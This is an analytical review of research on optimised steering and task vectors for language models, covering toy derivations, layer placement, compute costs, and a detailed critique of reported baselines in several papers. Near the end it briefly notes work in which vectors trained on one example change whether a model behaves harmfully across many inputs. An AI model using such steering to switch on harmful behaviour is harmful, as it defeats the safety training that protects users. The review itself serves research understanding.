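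$$p(\text{cold}) = \frac{e^0}{e^1 + e^0} = 0.269$$

and a loss of $-\ln 0.269 = 1.313$. For this kind of loss, the derivative with respect to each score is the word's probability, minus one if the word is the right answer. That makes $0.731$ for "hot" and $0.269 - 1 = -0.731$ for "cold". The output directions are the two coordinate axes, so these are also the derivatives with respect to $\Delta$. One step of size 1 against the gradient gives

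$$\Delta = (-0.731,\; 0.731)$$

The activation is now $(0.269, 0.731)$, and the probability of "cold" has risen to 0.61. With one training pair, the method works.

In the reverse pair, the query "cold" has the activation $(0, 1)$ and the right answer is "hot". Without a vector, the probability of "hot" is again 0.269. Adding the same $\Delta$ moves the activation to $(-0.731, 1.731)$ and cuts that probability to 0.079.

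| Query | Right answer | Probability without $\Delta$ | Probability with $\Delta$ | Loss without $\Delta$ | Loss with $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | cold | 0.269 | 0.614 | 1.313 | 0.489 |
| cold | hot | 0.269 | 0.079 | 1.313 | 2.544 |
| Average | | 0.269 | 0.346 | 1.313 | 1.516 |

The average loss has risen, even though the average probability of the right answer has too. Training on both pairs would have left $\Delta$ at 0, because the gradients there, $(0.731, -0.731)$ for the first pair and $(-0.731, 0.731)$ for the reverse pair, cancel.

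A longer search or a better optimiser wouldn't help, because no $\Delta$ can get both pairs right. Let $s$ be the amount by which $\Delta$ raises the score of "cold" relative to that of "hot". The first pair comes out right only if $s$ is greater than 1, and the reverse pair only if $s$ is less than $-1$, so the two conditions can't both hold. Todd and colleagues described this obstacle for word representations, and it also applies to training a vector.

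By the last layer, a real model given "hot:" may already have raised the score of "cold" while still scoring a price or a definition higher. A constant shift that lowers the scores of prices and definitions could then make the right answer score highest for many words at once. Because the shift is the same for every query, any choice between "hot" and "cold" that depends on the query must come from the earlier layers.

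### How later layers get around the obstacle

Adding the vector earlier removes the obstacle, because a later layer can then respond to the vector and the query together. To see how, give the toy activation a third number $t$, which is zero unless the vector changes it. Then add one more layer with two units:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\; a_{\text{hot}} + t - 1), \qquad u_2 = \max(0,\; a_{\text{cold}} + t - 1)$$

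Here $a_{\text{hot}}$ and $a_{\text{cold}}$ are the first two numbers of the activation. The layer adds $u_1 \cdot (-1, 1) + u_2 \cdot (1, -1)$ to them. When $t = 0$, both units give zero for either word, so the two numbers stay the same. When $t = 1$, the query "hot" activates only $u_1$, which turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$, and "cold" activates only $u_2$, which turns $(0, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$.

The constant vector $\Delta = (0, 0, 1)$ therefore raises the probability of the right answer to 0.731 in both directions. A small positive $t$ lowers the loss on both pairs, so their gradients reinforce each other once $t$ is above zero. The vector switches on a computation that the layer can already do, so this works only if the model learned such a computation beforehand.

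Results from real models fit this account, although none tests it directly. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors have almost no effect when added in the late layers, and that the drop is sharpest in the largest models. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a vector that still had one layer to pass through improved accuracy more than a vector at the last layer. Subramani and colleagues found that vectors added just before the final matrix failed almost completely.

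Having layers left is not always enough. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* tested Hendel and colleagues' kind of vector in Llama-7B on tasks that mix both directions of a mapping. The vector turned lower-case letters into capitals 91% of the time and capitals into lower case 99% of the time. When the task was to switch each letter to the other case, accuracy fell to 55%, against 100% with ten examples in the prompt. Mixed English-French translation fell to 35%, against 54% with the prompt. Antonyms were one of two exceptions, with 73% for the vector and 83% for the prompt. (The other exception was copying a letter.)

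The paper explains this by conjecturing that a task vector acts like a single example. In a simplified transformer, one example allows only a rank-one mapping, in which every output is a multiple of the same vector. Such a mapping can swap two different vectors only if one is the negative of the other. The activations for words with opposite meanings may come close to this. Subtracting the average of the two toy activations turns "hot" into $(0.5, -0.5)$ and "cold" into $(-0.5, 0.5)$. There is no reason to expect the same of "a" and "A". The tested vectors were all extracted, so training on labels might find vectors that also handle the other tasks.

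### Choices that use up labelled pairs

The training loop does not determine the layer, the strength of each penalty, the step size or when to stop. Choosing any of these by trying several values and keeping the best requires labelled pairs held out from training, because a vector that has memorised its training pairs will score perfectly on them.

A small validation set is not very reliable either. Suppose a vector is right half the time no matter which of 32 layers it is added to, and someone scores each layer on ten validation pairs. If the errors at different layers were independent, the chance that at least one layer gets eight or more right would be about 83%. The best layer would look much better than the others by luck alone. Errors at neighbouring layers are surely correlated, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

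When to stop training matters because a vector usually fits the general pattern before it fits the peculiarities of its training pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore use early stopping. Their antonym data has 600 pairs for training and 400 for testing. From the 600, they use 240 to train the vector and 160 for validation. They train for at most ten rounds, each on 100 randomly drawn pairs, and stop sooner if validation accuracy hasn't improved for two rounds. They keep the vector with the highest validation accuracy. Training and validation together use 400 labelled pairs, forty times as many as a ten-shot prompt.

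Yang and colleagues also use weight decay, which with their settings shrinks the whole vector by one part in 100,000 at each step. Ten rounds of 100 pairs allow at most 1,000 steps, so the vector shrinks by at most about 1% in total. Early stopping, which uses up the 160 validation pairs, must therefore provide nearly all of the protection against overfitting.

Other ways of choosing settings need fewer labels. A setting fixed in advance needs none. Yang and colleagues, for example, put the vector at the middle layer for most of their experiments. A user can also find good settings on tasks with plenty of data and use them on the new task. With only ten pairs, a user can train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each pair has been the test. This uses every pair for both training and testing, but it takes ten training runs for each setting, and the result is still an average over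 ten answers.

### Running costs

Once trained, the vector adds almost no computation. Adding it takes 4,096 additions, while Llama3-8B performs about 16 billion arithmetic operations for every token. On a film-review task with Llama3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues measured 0.024 seconds per query with their vector, 0.032 seconds with LoRA, and 0.026 seconds with prefix tuning, which trains extra inputs for the attention heads. All three methods used practically the same number of operations. The comparison doesn't include few-shot prompting.

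Ten antonym pairs add about forty tokens to a two-token query, so without any shortcut the model does roughly twenty times as much computation. The delay increases by a much smaller factor, because the model processes prompt tokens in parallel, and with so few tokens most of the time goes into loading the weights from memory.

Training the vector also takes computation. Suppose it requires 100 passes over the ten pairs, each with a forward and a backward computation of about equal size. If each query is two tokens long, training takes as much computation as processing 4,000 tokens, which is the number of tokens in the examples of 100 ten-shot prompts. The vector would begin to save computation after about 100 queries. Trying all 32 layers would raise that number to about 3,200.

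The examples come before the query, so their activations are the same whatever the query is. A program can therefore process the forty tokens once and cache the results that later tokens use. In Llama3-8B, the cache takes up about 5 megabytes at 16-bit precision, compared with 8 kilobytes for the vector and 16 gigabytes for the model itself. Each new token must still attend to the forty cached positions, which adds roughly 0.1% to its computation. At that rate, the vector would have to be used for more than a million queries to save as much computation as its training took.

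The vector's advantage over prompting grows with the length of the examples. Thirty film reviews of 100 tokens each would fill almost 400 megabytes of cache and add about 10% to the computation for every new token. Kwon and colleagues also used prompts much longer than a list of word pairs when they measured a nearly tenfold saving in time.

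## The ten-example experiment and its prompting baseline

A cached ten-shot prompt takes so little compute to run that a vector for antonyms or word translation is worth training only if it gives better answers. Nguyen and colleagues report that it does, in work presented at the language-technology conference NAACL in April 2025. Llama3-8B correctly translated 79.5% of the English test words into French with their vector, but none with ten solved pairs in its prompt. The zero score is so odd that it needs checking before the gap can count as evidence for vectors.

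### Ten pairs and a vector at layer 4

For each of the four word tasks, Nguyen and colleagues trained one vector on ten pairs, with both penalties in the loss, and added it at layer 4. They wrote the pairs in the bare form "hello:bonjour". Their baselines were zero-shot and ten-shot prompting, each with and without a function vector. The table gives exact-match accuracy on test words, in per cent. The ± figures probably show the spread over five random seeds, since that is the number they report for their comparison of layers.

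| Method | English-French | English-German | Antonym | Synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 6.9 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 0.5 | 5.0 ± 2.6 | 5.1 ± 1.2 |
| Ten-shot prompting | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 7.5 ± 1.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Zero-shot with function vector | 12.9 ± 4.2 | 5.4 ± 1.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 12.4 ± 2.3 |
| Ten-shot with function vector | 24.1 ± 5.3 | 12.3 ± 3.1 | 5.6 ± 1.3 | 12.2 ± 2.8 |
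| Optimised vector | 79.5 ± 2.4 | 62.0 ± 4.1 | 51.4 ± 6.3 | 34.9 ± 8.5 |

The optimised vector scores highest on all four tasks, and its lead is many times the spread between runs. Ten-shot prompting scores lowest or ties for lowest on three of them. It averages 1.9% across all four, compared with 4.8% for zero-shot prompting, so adding ten correct examples apparently made the model perform worse.

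The experiment may have used more than ten labelled pairs per task. Nguyen and colleagues compared layers by exact match, using vectors trained without the penalties, but they don't state in the main text which pairs they scored. If they chose layer 4 this way and scored the layers on pairs beyond the ten used for training, those extra pairs count towards the total. Any extra pairs they used to choose the penalty strength of 0.01 also count, unless they fixed that value in advance.

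### GPT-4 as a second grader

Because exact match rejects good answers that aren't in the data set, Nguyen and colleagues also asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, whether each answer was acceptable. They put the question five times for every word and accepted the answer if GPT-4 approved it at least three times. The results, again in per cent, are quite different in places:

| Method | English-French | English-German | Antonym | Synonym |
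|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 2.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Ten-shot prompting | 18.8 | 3.0 | 12.9 | 10.9 |
| Zero-shot with function vector | 17.3 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 17.9 |
| Ten-shot with function vector | 26.7 | 13.3 | 17.8 | 61.4 |
| Optimised vector | 76.8 | 87.2 | 90.2 | 74.0 |

The vector's antonym score rises from 51.4% under exact match to 90.2% when GPT-4 grades the answers. GPT-4 accepted most of the supposed errors as good opposites, so exact match greatly understates the vector's performance. The new grades also change one of the comparisons. On synonyms, ten-shot prompting with a function vector rises from 12.2% to 61.4%, which cuts the optimised vector's lead from about 23 points to 13.

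The GPT-4 grade is lower than exact match in three cells: zero-shot prompting on French (2.0% against 6.9%), ten-shot prompting on German (3.0% against 7.5%) and the optimised vector on French (76.8% against 79.5%). An answer identical to the reference should normally be graded as acceptable, so GPT-4 grading, the more lenient measure, ought to give the higher score.

The more likely reason is that GPT-4 graded a smaller sample of words, though it may instead have rejected some of the dictionary's own translations. Nguyen and colleagues give fourteen of the twenty grades to three decimal places, and seven of these are multiples of 1/101 after rounding, such as 19/101 = 0.188 and 62/101 = 0.614. Chance would produce one or two. If GPT-4 graded about a hundred words in each case, a true rate of 80% would have a standard error of 4 points, so the 2.7-point gap for the vector on French would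 be within ordinary sampling error. The gaps for the two prompting scores would be somewhat less likely to arise by chance.

Grading with GPT-4 instead of exact match raises the vector's score by 25 points on German translation but lowers it slightly on French. Sampling doesn't explain the difference, because Todd and colleagues built both word lists from the same source and filtered them in the same way. German nouns are capitalised, so perhaps exact match rejected answers with the wrong case and GPT-4 accepted them.

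### Penalties, LoRA and other ways to train on ten pairs

When Nguyen and colleagues trained the vector without the two penalties, exact match fell from 79.5% to 50.4% on French, from 62.0% to 30.2% on German, and from 51.4% to 37.1% on antonyms. A large loss from overfitting is to be expected with only ten training pairs. The drop on synonyms, from 34.9% to 31.4%, is well within the spread of 8.5 points and could be noise.

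The experiment switched off both penalties together, so it can't separate the effects of the lasso and the group lasso. It therefore doesn't specifically support the idea that the vector should act on few attention heads. Early stopping, which Yang and colleagues rely on, might have prevented much of the same overfitting, but it needs held-out pairs.

The next table compares the vector with three forms of fine-tuning and an in-context vector on three of the four tasks, using exact match in per cent. It also includes the vector without penalties. IA3 trains factors that scale some of the model's internal activations. A soft prompt consists of artificial input tokens whose activations come from gradient descent instead of the vocabulary.

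| Method | English-French | English-German | Antonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context vector | 39.6 | 42.3 | 0.8 |
| IA3 | 52.1 | 38.5 | 32.1 |
| Soft prompt | 71.0 | 22.1 | 31.4 |
| LoRA | 68.1 | 60.6 | 42.7 |
| Optimised vector without penalties | 50.4 | 30.2 | 37.1 |
| Optimised vector | 79.5 | 62.0 | 51.4 |

LoRA comes closest to the vector overall, but the vector scores 11.4 points higher on French and 8.7 points higher on antonyms. On German the vector scores 1.4 points higher, which is less than its spread of 4.1, so the two are practically level there. Nguyen and colleagues give no spread for LoRA.

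The LoRA in this test was also unusually small. A rank-4 addition to a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns has $4(m+n)$ adjustable numbers. In one layer of Llama3-8B, the matrix that computes the attention heads' queries measures 4,096 by 4,096, and the one that computes their values measures 4,096 by 1,024. Together they give

$$4(4096 + 4096) + 4(4096 + 1024) = 53{,}248$$

which is exactly the number of parameters that Nguyen and colleagues report. So they seem to have applied LoRA to a single layer. Applying it to the same two matrices in all 32 layers, as people usually do, would take about 1.7 million numbers. It is hard to guess whether that would help with ten examples, because a larger addition can also overfit more. The comparison does make sense as a contest between two small changes to one layer, and there the vector does somewhat better with a thirteenth of the parameters.

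This experiment was a weak test of the in-context vector, because Nguyen and colleagues used the default strength of 0.1 and ten examples on every task. Brumley and colleagues tuned the settings for each task and generally got large improvements over the bare query. The vector's score of 0.8% on antonyms, compared with 5.0% for the bare query, is more likely to reflect an unsuitable setting than the limits of the method.

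Conversely, Nguyen and colleagues gave the soft prompt some help by initialising it with a description of the task, such as "the French translation of this word". They also trained eight more artificial tokens. Their main text mentions no such description in the zero-shot and ten-shot prompts. A written instruction would have been an easy baseline to add, and a strong one for Llama-3.1-8B. Davidson and colleagues measured 82.0% for this model with the best short or long instruction for each task, averaged over fifty tasks, including all four used here.

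### The same six numbers in two tables

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the vector experiment on two other models. In their preprint, Mistral-7B scores 52.1% on French, 38.5% on German and 32.1% on antonyms. Gemma2-2B, a smaller model from Google, scores 71.0%, 22.1% and 31.4%. These six scores are identical to those in the IA3 and soft-prompt rows of the comparison with fine-tuning, and appear in the same order.

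Two different experiments are very unlikely to agree to the third decimal place on all six values. Somebody probably copied two rows from one table to the other while preparing the paper. It is unclear which table has the right values, or whether either does. Until the correct figures are known, we can't use the evidence that the vector works in other models or that it beats IA3 and soft prompts. The LoRA and in-context-vector rows are not duplicated.

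The duplicated rows also affect Nguyen and colleagues' broader claim that their method scales well with model capacity, which they base on Llama3-8B doing best of the three models. Even if the numbers are right, they hardly support this claim, because Mistral-7B has nearly three times as many parameters as Gemma2-2B but scores 19 points lower on French. The models also differ in training data and design, so comparing several sizes of one model would be a better test.

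The preprint with these rows dates from 10 February 2025, two months before the conference. The published abstract is worded slightly differently but makes the same claims about accuracy and sample efficiency. Anyone citing the results for IA3, soft prompts, Mistral or Gemma should first compare these rows with the tables in the conference proceedings, then cite the proceedings.

### Matching the answers of survey groups

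The vector's other big win is on a different kind of task. OpinionQA is a collection of US survey questions with the answers of different groups of people. Nguyen and colleagues trained a vector for each of four groups, so that the probabilities the model gives to the answer options would match the shares of the group that chose them. For a question with options $o$, model probabilities $q(o)$ and group shares $\pi(o)$, the loss is

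$$D = \sum_o q(o) \ln \frac{q(o)}{\pi(o)}$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence again, and Nguyen and colleagues also use it to score the methods on test questions, where lower is better.

| Group | Zero-shot | Ten-shot | Optimised vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $100,000 or more | 2.761 | 1.665 | 0.283 |
| Income below $30,000 | 2.451 | 2.047 | 0.260 |
| Political moderates | 3.451 | 2.342 | 0.260 |
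| Northeast | 4.131 | 2.244 | 0.288 |
| Average | 3.200 | 2.074 | 0.273 |

In this experiment the examples in the prompt do help, but the vector still does much better. The baselines are weaker than they look, though. Suppose a question has four options and the group splits 40, 30, 20 and 10%. A model that knows nothing about the group and gives each option a probability of one quarter scores 0.12. If the group splits 70, 20, 8 and 2%, the same model scores 0.71. Equal probabilities could therefore do far better than the ten-shot prompt, and on evenly split questions they could beat the vector's average. Nguyen and colleagues don't report this baseline, and without it we can't tell how much the vector learned about the groups.

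The ten-shot score of 2.074 implies that the model favours answers that at most about 13% of the group gave, taking a geometric mean weighted by the model's probabilities. This is because the part of $D$ that contains $\ln q(o)$ is never positive, so $D$ can't exceed the average of $\ln(1/\pi(o))$ under those probabilities. Picking an option at random and assigning it full probability gives a similar score, 1.51 in the first example and 2.10 in the second. The model may be too confident, or the prompt may fail to convey that the answer should reflect a whole group.

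A vector can reduce an error like that by making the model less certain about every question, without encoding anything about what moderates or Northeasterners think. The near-identical scores for the four groups fit this explanation, but they would also fit vectors that captured each group's views equally well. One could distinguish these explanations by scoring the vector trained on high earners against low earners' answers. If it scored just as well, it would have learned to spread the model's probabilities but little about high earners' views.

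The vector's training also gives it an advantage in the comparison. Its training examples contain the full distribution of answers, and the training minimises the same divergence that the test measures. The main text does not specify how many training questions there were or how the ten-shot prompt presented a distribution. If the prompt showed only one answer per question, it contained much less information than the vector's training set.

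### Few-shot accuracy on the same word lists

Other researchers' results on the same word lists make a score of zero very hard to believe. Todd and colleagues tested their function vectors only on words that the model had answered correctly with ten examples, so a ten-shot score of zero on antonyms or French would have left them no words to test. GPT-J, the weakest of their models, answered some words correctly on both tasks. Todd and colleagues also dropped tasks on which ten examples gave GPT-J no advantage over always guessing the most common answer. They kept synonyms, so GPT-J must have scored above zero there too, although the threshold was low because the list has thousands of different answers.

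They measured ten-shot accuracy directly on harder versions of two tasks. The query is a list of words, and the model must pick the last one and give its antonym or its French translation. These scores, in per cent, cover all the available queries, including those on which the model fails:

| Model | Antonym of the last word | French for the last word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 25 | 45 |
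| Llama 2 13B | 53 | 75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 67 | 84 |

These scores are likely to be higher because the query is a single word, so the model no longer has to work out which word matters. Todd and colleagues count an answer as correct if its first token is right. That should matter little for antonyms, because they kept only words that form a single token, but it slightly inflates the French scores. In Hendel and colleagues' tests, which used other word lists, LLaMA 13B scored 80% on antonyms and 84% on French with examples in the prompt.

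The closest match to Nguyen and colleagues' model is Llama-3.1-8B, its successor of the same size. Davidson and colleagues found that it averaged 82.1% across their fifty tasks with ten examples and 12.8% with only the query. Three of the fifty tasks could still have scored zero if the other 47 averaged 87.3%. But Llama-3.1-8B would then have to fail completely on antonyms and French, where a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters succeeded, while doing very well on almost everything else.

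Davidson and colleagues also tested smaller and older models, and none scored close to zero. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 65.6% with ten examples, and Llama 2 7B averaged 74.0%. A problem with the ten-shot runs is much more likely than Llama3-8B being unable to continue a list of opposites.

### What could produce a score of zero

Nguyen and colleagues show one sample pair in their main text but no complete ten-shot prompt, so any explanation of the zeros is a hypothesis. They say they will release their code, and someone could then print a few prompts and answers and probably find the cause within minutes.

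GPT-4 accepted 18.8% of the ten-shot answers on French, but none matched the reference in any run. For the optimised vector, the acceptance and match rates on French differ by less than three points, so acceptable French answers are usually identical to the reference. If the accepted ten-shot answers had been clean single words, many of them should have matched too. They probably contained something extra that GPT-4 ignored, such as a space, a quotation mark or a second word.

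Spaces are a common source of this kind of error. Llama 3 has different tokens for "bad" and "bad" with a space in front. If the examples have a space after the colon, the model will produce one too, and a strict comparison with "bad" will always fail unless the program removes the space. The optimised vector would avoid this problem because it is trained to make the model produce the reference answer in exactly the form the test requires.

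A space at the end of the prompt does more harm. In the model's training text, the space is usually joined to the following word, so a prompt that already ends in a space forces an unusual continuation and makes the answers themselves worse. This would help to explain why GPT-4 also rejected more than 80% of the ten-shot answers on every task. A fault that affects only the comparison with the reference can't explain that, unless GPT-4 treated untidy output as wrong.

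The prompt may also lack a separator. Without the final colon, the model would have to supply it, and the output ":cold" doesn't match "cold". Without line breaks between the pairs, the model would have to continue a confusing text like "good:badtall:short". Both mistakes are easy to make in code that joins strings, particularly if it was written mainly to process single queries for training a vector.

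A base model also doesn't stop after the answer. Given ten pairs, it will write "cold", start a new line and invent an eleventh pair. A program that compared the whole output with "cold" would mark every answer wrong. Brumley and colleagues avoid this by checking only the first word. But a base model also runs on after a query without examples, and zero-shot prompting still scored about 5%. So the program must have cut off at least some outputs, and this explanation works only if something else made it fail when the prompt contained examples.

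Tokenisation is a less likely explanation. Nguyen and colleagues define the training target as the next token, and some French and German words consist of several tokens. If the test also allowed only one token, those words could never match. But that would lower the scores of all the methods, and the vector still reached 79.5% on French.

The bare format alone is unlikely to be the cause. Todd et al. and Davidson et al. made the layout clearer by putting "Q:" before each query and "A:" before each answer. But Todd et al. also tested GPT-J with twenty other templates, including one with a plain arrow between the two words. Even with shuffled answers in the examples, average accuracy over six tasks fell only from 39.1% in the original template to 32.3% in the others.

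Mixing up the base and instruction-tuned models wouldn't be enough to explain this either. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.6% with ten examples, slightly more than the base model, so it can't often have replied with a sentence instead of a word.

None of these explanations fits the German result well. Ten-shot prompting got 7.5% of German words exactly right, so the program could recognise at least some correct ten-shot answers. A fault that applied to all tasks in the same way should have produced zero there too. Perhaps the prompts for the four tasks weren't built identically. Adding a function vector also raised the ten-shot score on French from zero to 24.1%. The vector may have changed the form of the answers, or Nguyen and colleagues may have run those tests with Todd and colleagues' code, which has its own template and scoring rule.

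### Were the function vectors weak too?

In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues' function vectors produced nearly half as many correct antonyms and French translations as prompting with ten examples. When Nguyen and colleagues tested function vectors on a newer model, they scored 0.0% on antonyms and 12.9% on French translations. The two studies used different selections of words, but the drop is still large.

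A method that works in GPT-J can fail in Llama3-8B without any error in the code. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and Hendel and colleagues' task vectors on 36 models from 14 families in *Steering off Course*. Their eleven tasks included antonyms and translation between English and both French and German. The results varied enormously between models, and many models did not improve even after a search over the layer, the strength of the vector and the number of attention heads.

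The same study suggests that a fair test requires tuning the function vector for each model. Da Silva and colleagues tried between 2 and 1,024 heads and strengths from 0.5 to 64, because a sum of a few heads' outputs can be too small to have much effect. The best layer also varies. In Llama-3.1-8B, Davidson and colleagues found that function vectors from examples worked best at layer 8 and those from instructions at layer 15. Nguyen and colleagues' main text doesn't give the heads, strength or layer they used.

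The paper also doesn't report how many pairs it used for each function vector. If it used the same ten pairs as for its own method, the function vectors had far less data than their inventors used. The comparison would be a fair test of sample efficiency, but a poor score would be weak evidence of how well function vectors work with plenty of data.

### The explanation in the paper

In their one sentence about the gap, Nguyen and colleagues write that the main reason for it is that their method "is based on a smaller training sample size", and that the optimisation extracts the task signal efficiently.

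The first part of the sentence can't be right as it stands. A smaller sample is a handicap, so it can't explain a higher score, and the sample isn't smaller than the prompt's, since both contain ten pairs. The sentence makes more sense as a comparison with function vectors, which normally need many prompts. It could mean that the optimised vector works better than function vectors when data are scarce, which is plausible but has no bearing on the ten-shot prompt.

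The second part may be true, but it mostly restates the result, because it doesn't explain why the vector gets more out of ten pairs than the prompt does. It also doesn't explain why adding correct examples to the prompt lowered the model's accuracy on French from 6.9% to zero. If the model were only using the examples inefficiently, accuracy should have stayed at roughly the zero-shot level.

### The vector's scores on their own

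The vector's accuracy doesn't depend on the quality of the prompts. It was measured on test words and is far above the zero-shot score on all four tasks, and GPT-4's grades are as high or higher on most of them. LoRA reached 42.7 to 68.1% with the same number of training pairs, so scores in this range are credible for gradient training on ten examples. The duplicated rows call for some caution about all the tables, but none of the vector's main results looks impossible. It seems safe to accept that ten pairs can train a useful antonym or translation vector for Llama3-8B.

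The reported margins of 35 to 80 points can't be used to estimate what a user would gain by training a vector instead of writing the ten pairs into a prompt. On antonyms, the vector's exact-match score of 51.4% is about what Llama 2 13B achieved with ten examples on a harder task, finding the last word in a list and then giving its antonym. A working ten-shot prompt for Llama3-8B would probably do at least as well as the vector, and quite possibly better. On French, the vector's 79.5% lies between the scores of Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B on the harder task, so either the vector or a working prompt could score higher. There is less evidence for German and synonyms, but no reason to think that prompting would stay near zero.

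## Experiments with hundreds of examples and with one

Yang and colleagues compared an optimised vector with an effective few-shot prompt. In Llama3.1-8B, a single learned task vector at the middle layer averaged 83.49% over seven tasks. A prompt with eight solved examples scored slightly under 80%, and function vectors scored 37.30%. The learned vector's lead of about four points over the prompt is a small fraction of the margins Nguyen and colleagues reported, and the vector was trained on far more labelled examples than the prompt contained. A few researchers have trained vectors on a single example.

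### Seven tasks and four models

Three of the seven tasks come from Todd and colleagues' collection: giving antonyms, naming capital cities, and giving the first letter of a word in upper case. The other four are classification tasks. In SST-2 the model classifies a film review as positive or negative, in TREC it identifies the type of a question, and in SNLI and RTE it judges whether one statement follows from another.

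Yang and colleagues report only the average for this comparison, so the vector could have done better on classification and worse on antonyms. Such a split would not be surprising. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, few-shot prompting was hardly better than guessing on one classification task, and training on labels raised accuracy by 27 points. Antonyms leave less room for such a gain because a few examples already make the task clear.

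In the larger models that Yang and colleagues tested, the vector was not meaningfully more accurate than the prompt. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Eight-shot prompt | Vector alone | Eight-shot prompt with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | just under 80 | 83.49 | 84.61 |
| Yi-34B | 81.33 | 81.37 | 89.69 |
| Llama3-70B | 81.93 | 78.18 | 88.40 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.44 | 75.59 | 87.08 |

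For the last column, they trained a new vector with eight examples already in the prompt. The combination beat the prompt alone on all four models, by 1.6 to 8.4 points. So the vector can add information that the eight examples don't supply, which makes sense if it has learned from hundreds of others. A function vector has no such extra source, and adding one to the eight-shot prompt lowered Llama3.1-8B's accuracy to 74.78%.

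Yang and colleagues also tested longer answers. They used questions that offer a small reward now or a larger one later, and trained the vector to make the model choose the small one. ChatGPT-5 rated answers produced with the vector as more short-sighted than answers produced with examples in the prompt. But this task is easier for a fixed vector than translating sentences, because the model should behave the same way on every question.

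### Layers and positions

The learned task vector did best in the early layers, where it matched or beat the eight-shot prompt. Accuracy fell with depth, but the vector remained useful even late in the model, where extracted vectors hardly worked. It probably still worked there partly because it was tested on classification tasks. A fixed shift near the output can raise the scores of "positive" and "negative" above all other words, and earlier layers may already have determined which of the two fits the review.

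Yang and colleagues then varied where they added vectors in Llama3.1-8B, training a separate vector for each place. The figures are again percentages averaged over the seven tasks.

| Place | Learned task vectors | Function vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, middle layer | 83.49 | 37.30 |
| Fourth token, middle layer | 78.39 | 2.68 |
| Last five tokens, middle layer | 86.43 | 31.88 |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 82.44 | 6.05 |
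| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 51.39 | 0.38 |

The vector at the fourth token works because the last token can attend to it in the later layers. For the function vector in that row, Yang and colleagues summed the attention heads' outputs at the fourth token instead of the last. Todd and colleagues' method selects heads for their effect at the last token, so there is little reason to expect those heads' outputs at other tokens to convey the task.

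Using five positions improved accuracy slightly, and using many layers made little difference. (A second table gives 86.43% for many layers, the same score the main table gives for five positions, so one of the two figures is probably a copying mistake.) Combining the two changes cut accuracy to 51.39%. Yang and colleagues traced the loss to the three simple word tasks. If the classification tasks kept their accuracy, the word tasks must have lost about 75 points each on average.

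They attribute this to overfitting. One vector at each of five positions in eight layers makes forty vectors with about 164,000 numbers in total, far more than a simple task needs. Another possible explanation is that the vectors obscure the word in the query. The antonym prompts consist of a word followed by "Answer:", so the last five tokens cover the whole query, and vectors at every fourth layer would repeatedly alter the activations of a word such as "hot". In a film review, most of the words come before the last five tokens, so the vectors don't alter their activations. Measuring accuracy on the training pairs would help to distinguish the two explanations, because vectors that merely overfit should still get those pairs right.

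### Eleven film reviews ahead of LoRA

On SST-2, Yang and colleagues compared a vector at the first layer of Llama3.1-8B with two other ways of training a small change to the model. The vector scored 92.89%, LoRA 91.63% and prefix tuning 85.67%. These percentages match 810, 799 and 747 correct answers on the 872 reviews in SST-2's validation set. The vector therefore beat LoRA by eleven reviews, which could easily be chance.

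The LoRA and the prefix were both unusually small, as in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison with LoRA. The LoRA had rank 1 and changed one matrix in the first layer, for a total of 8,192 adjustable numbers. The prefix had 4,096, also all in the first layer. The experiment is good evidence that a vector is a sensible way to use 4,096 numbers, but it gives no reason to prefer a vector to LoRA when there is memory for a few million.

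### Four hundred labelled pairs against eight

The antonym vector used 400 labelled pairs for training and validation, while the prompt had eight. Yang and colleagues took as many labelled examples for each vector as the task had test examples, then divided them between training and validation. This gave the capital cities vector 97 examples and the SST-2 vector 872. Depending on the task, a vector had between twelve and more than a hundred times as many examples as the prompt.

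The result therefore supports only the conclusion that a vector trained on hundreds of labelled examples can do about as well as a prompt with eight examples, and sometimes a little better. It doesn't establish that the vector is sample-efficient.

Someone with 400 pairs could put more than eight of them in the prompt, though. In the bare "word:" format, 400 antonym pairs take about 1,600 tokens, and Llama3.1-8B accepts about 128,000. The user could also keep eight examples in the prompt and use the other pairs to find which eight work best. Yang and colleagues instead drew the eight at random for every query, so they didn't use the remaining labels to improve the prompt, but they did use a validation set to decide when to stop training the vector.

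### Training on one example

Dunefsky and Cohan, in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs* (2025), trained each vector on a single input $x$ and a single output text $y$. They used two losses, one to make the output more likely and one to make it less likely:

$$L_{\text{promote}}(v) = -\log p(y \mid x; v), \qquad L_{\text{suppress}}(v) = -\log\big(1 - p(y \mid x; v)\big)$$

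They also promoted one output while suppressing another. In several experiments on safety, a vector trained on one example could change whether a model behaved harmfully on many other inputs.

One example suffices only if the behaviour it demonstrates is much the same for every input. A model that can start its reply to one request in a certain way can start many other replies the same way. The correct antonym, however, depends on the input word. As in the two-word model, a vector trained only on "hot" and "cold" can reach a low loss by raising the score of "cold" for every query. The success of one-example training on general behaviours is therefore weak evidence that one pair could teach a word task.

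Even for general behaviours, a vector's success depends heavily on its training example. In one experiment, Dunefsky and Cohan trained 24 vectors with the same settings, twelve with each of two losses. The best vector had the intended effect on 96.9% of test inputs, but only three of the 24 exceeded 70%. A user who trains one vector on an arbitrary example should therefore expect a result considerably below 96.9%.

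A few more examples can help test whether a vector works. With another model, Dunefsky and Cohan trained a vector on one input but adjusted its strength by reading the model's responses to a handful of validation inputs. The chosen vector did well on the test set. The validation inputs need no written answers, but someone still has to judge the responses, which is a form of labelling.

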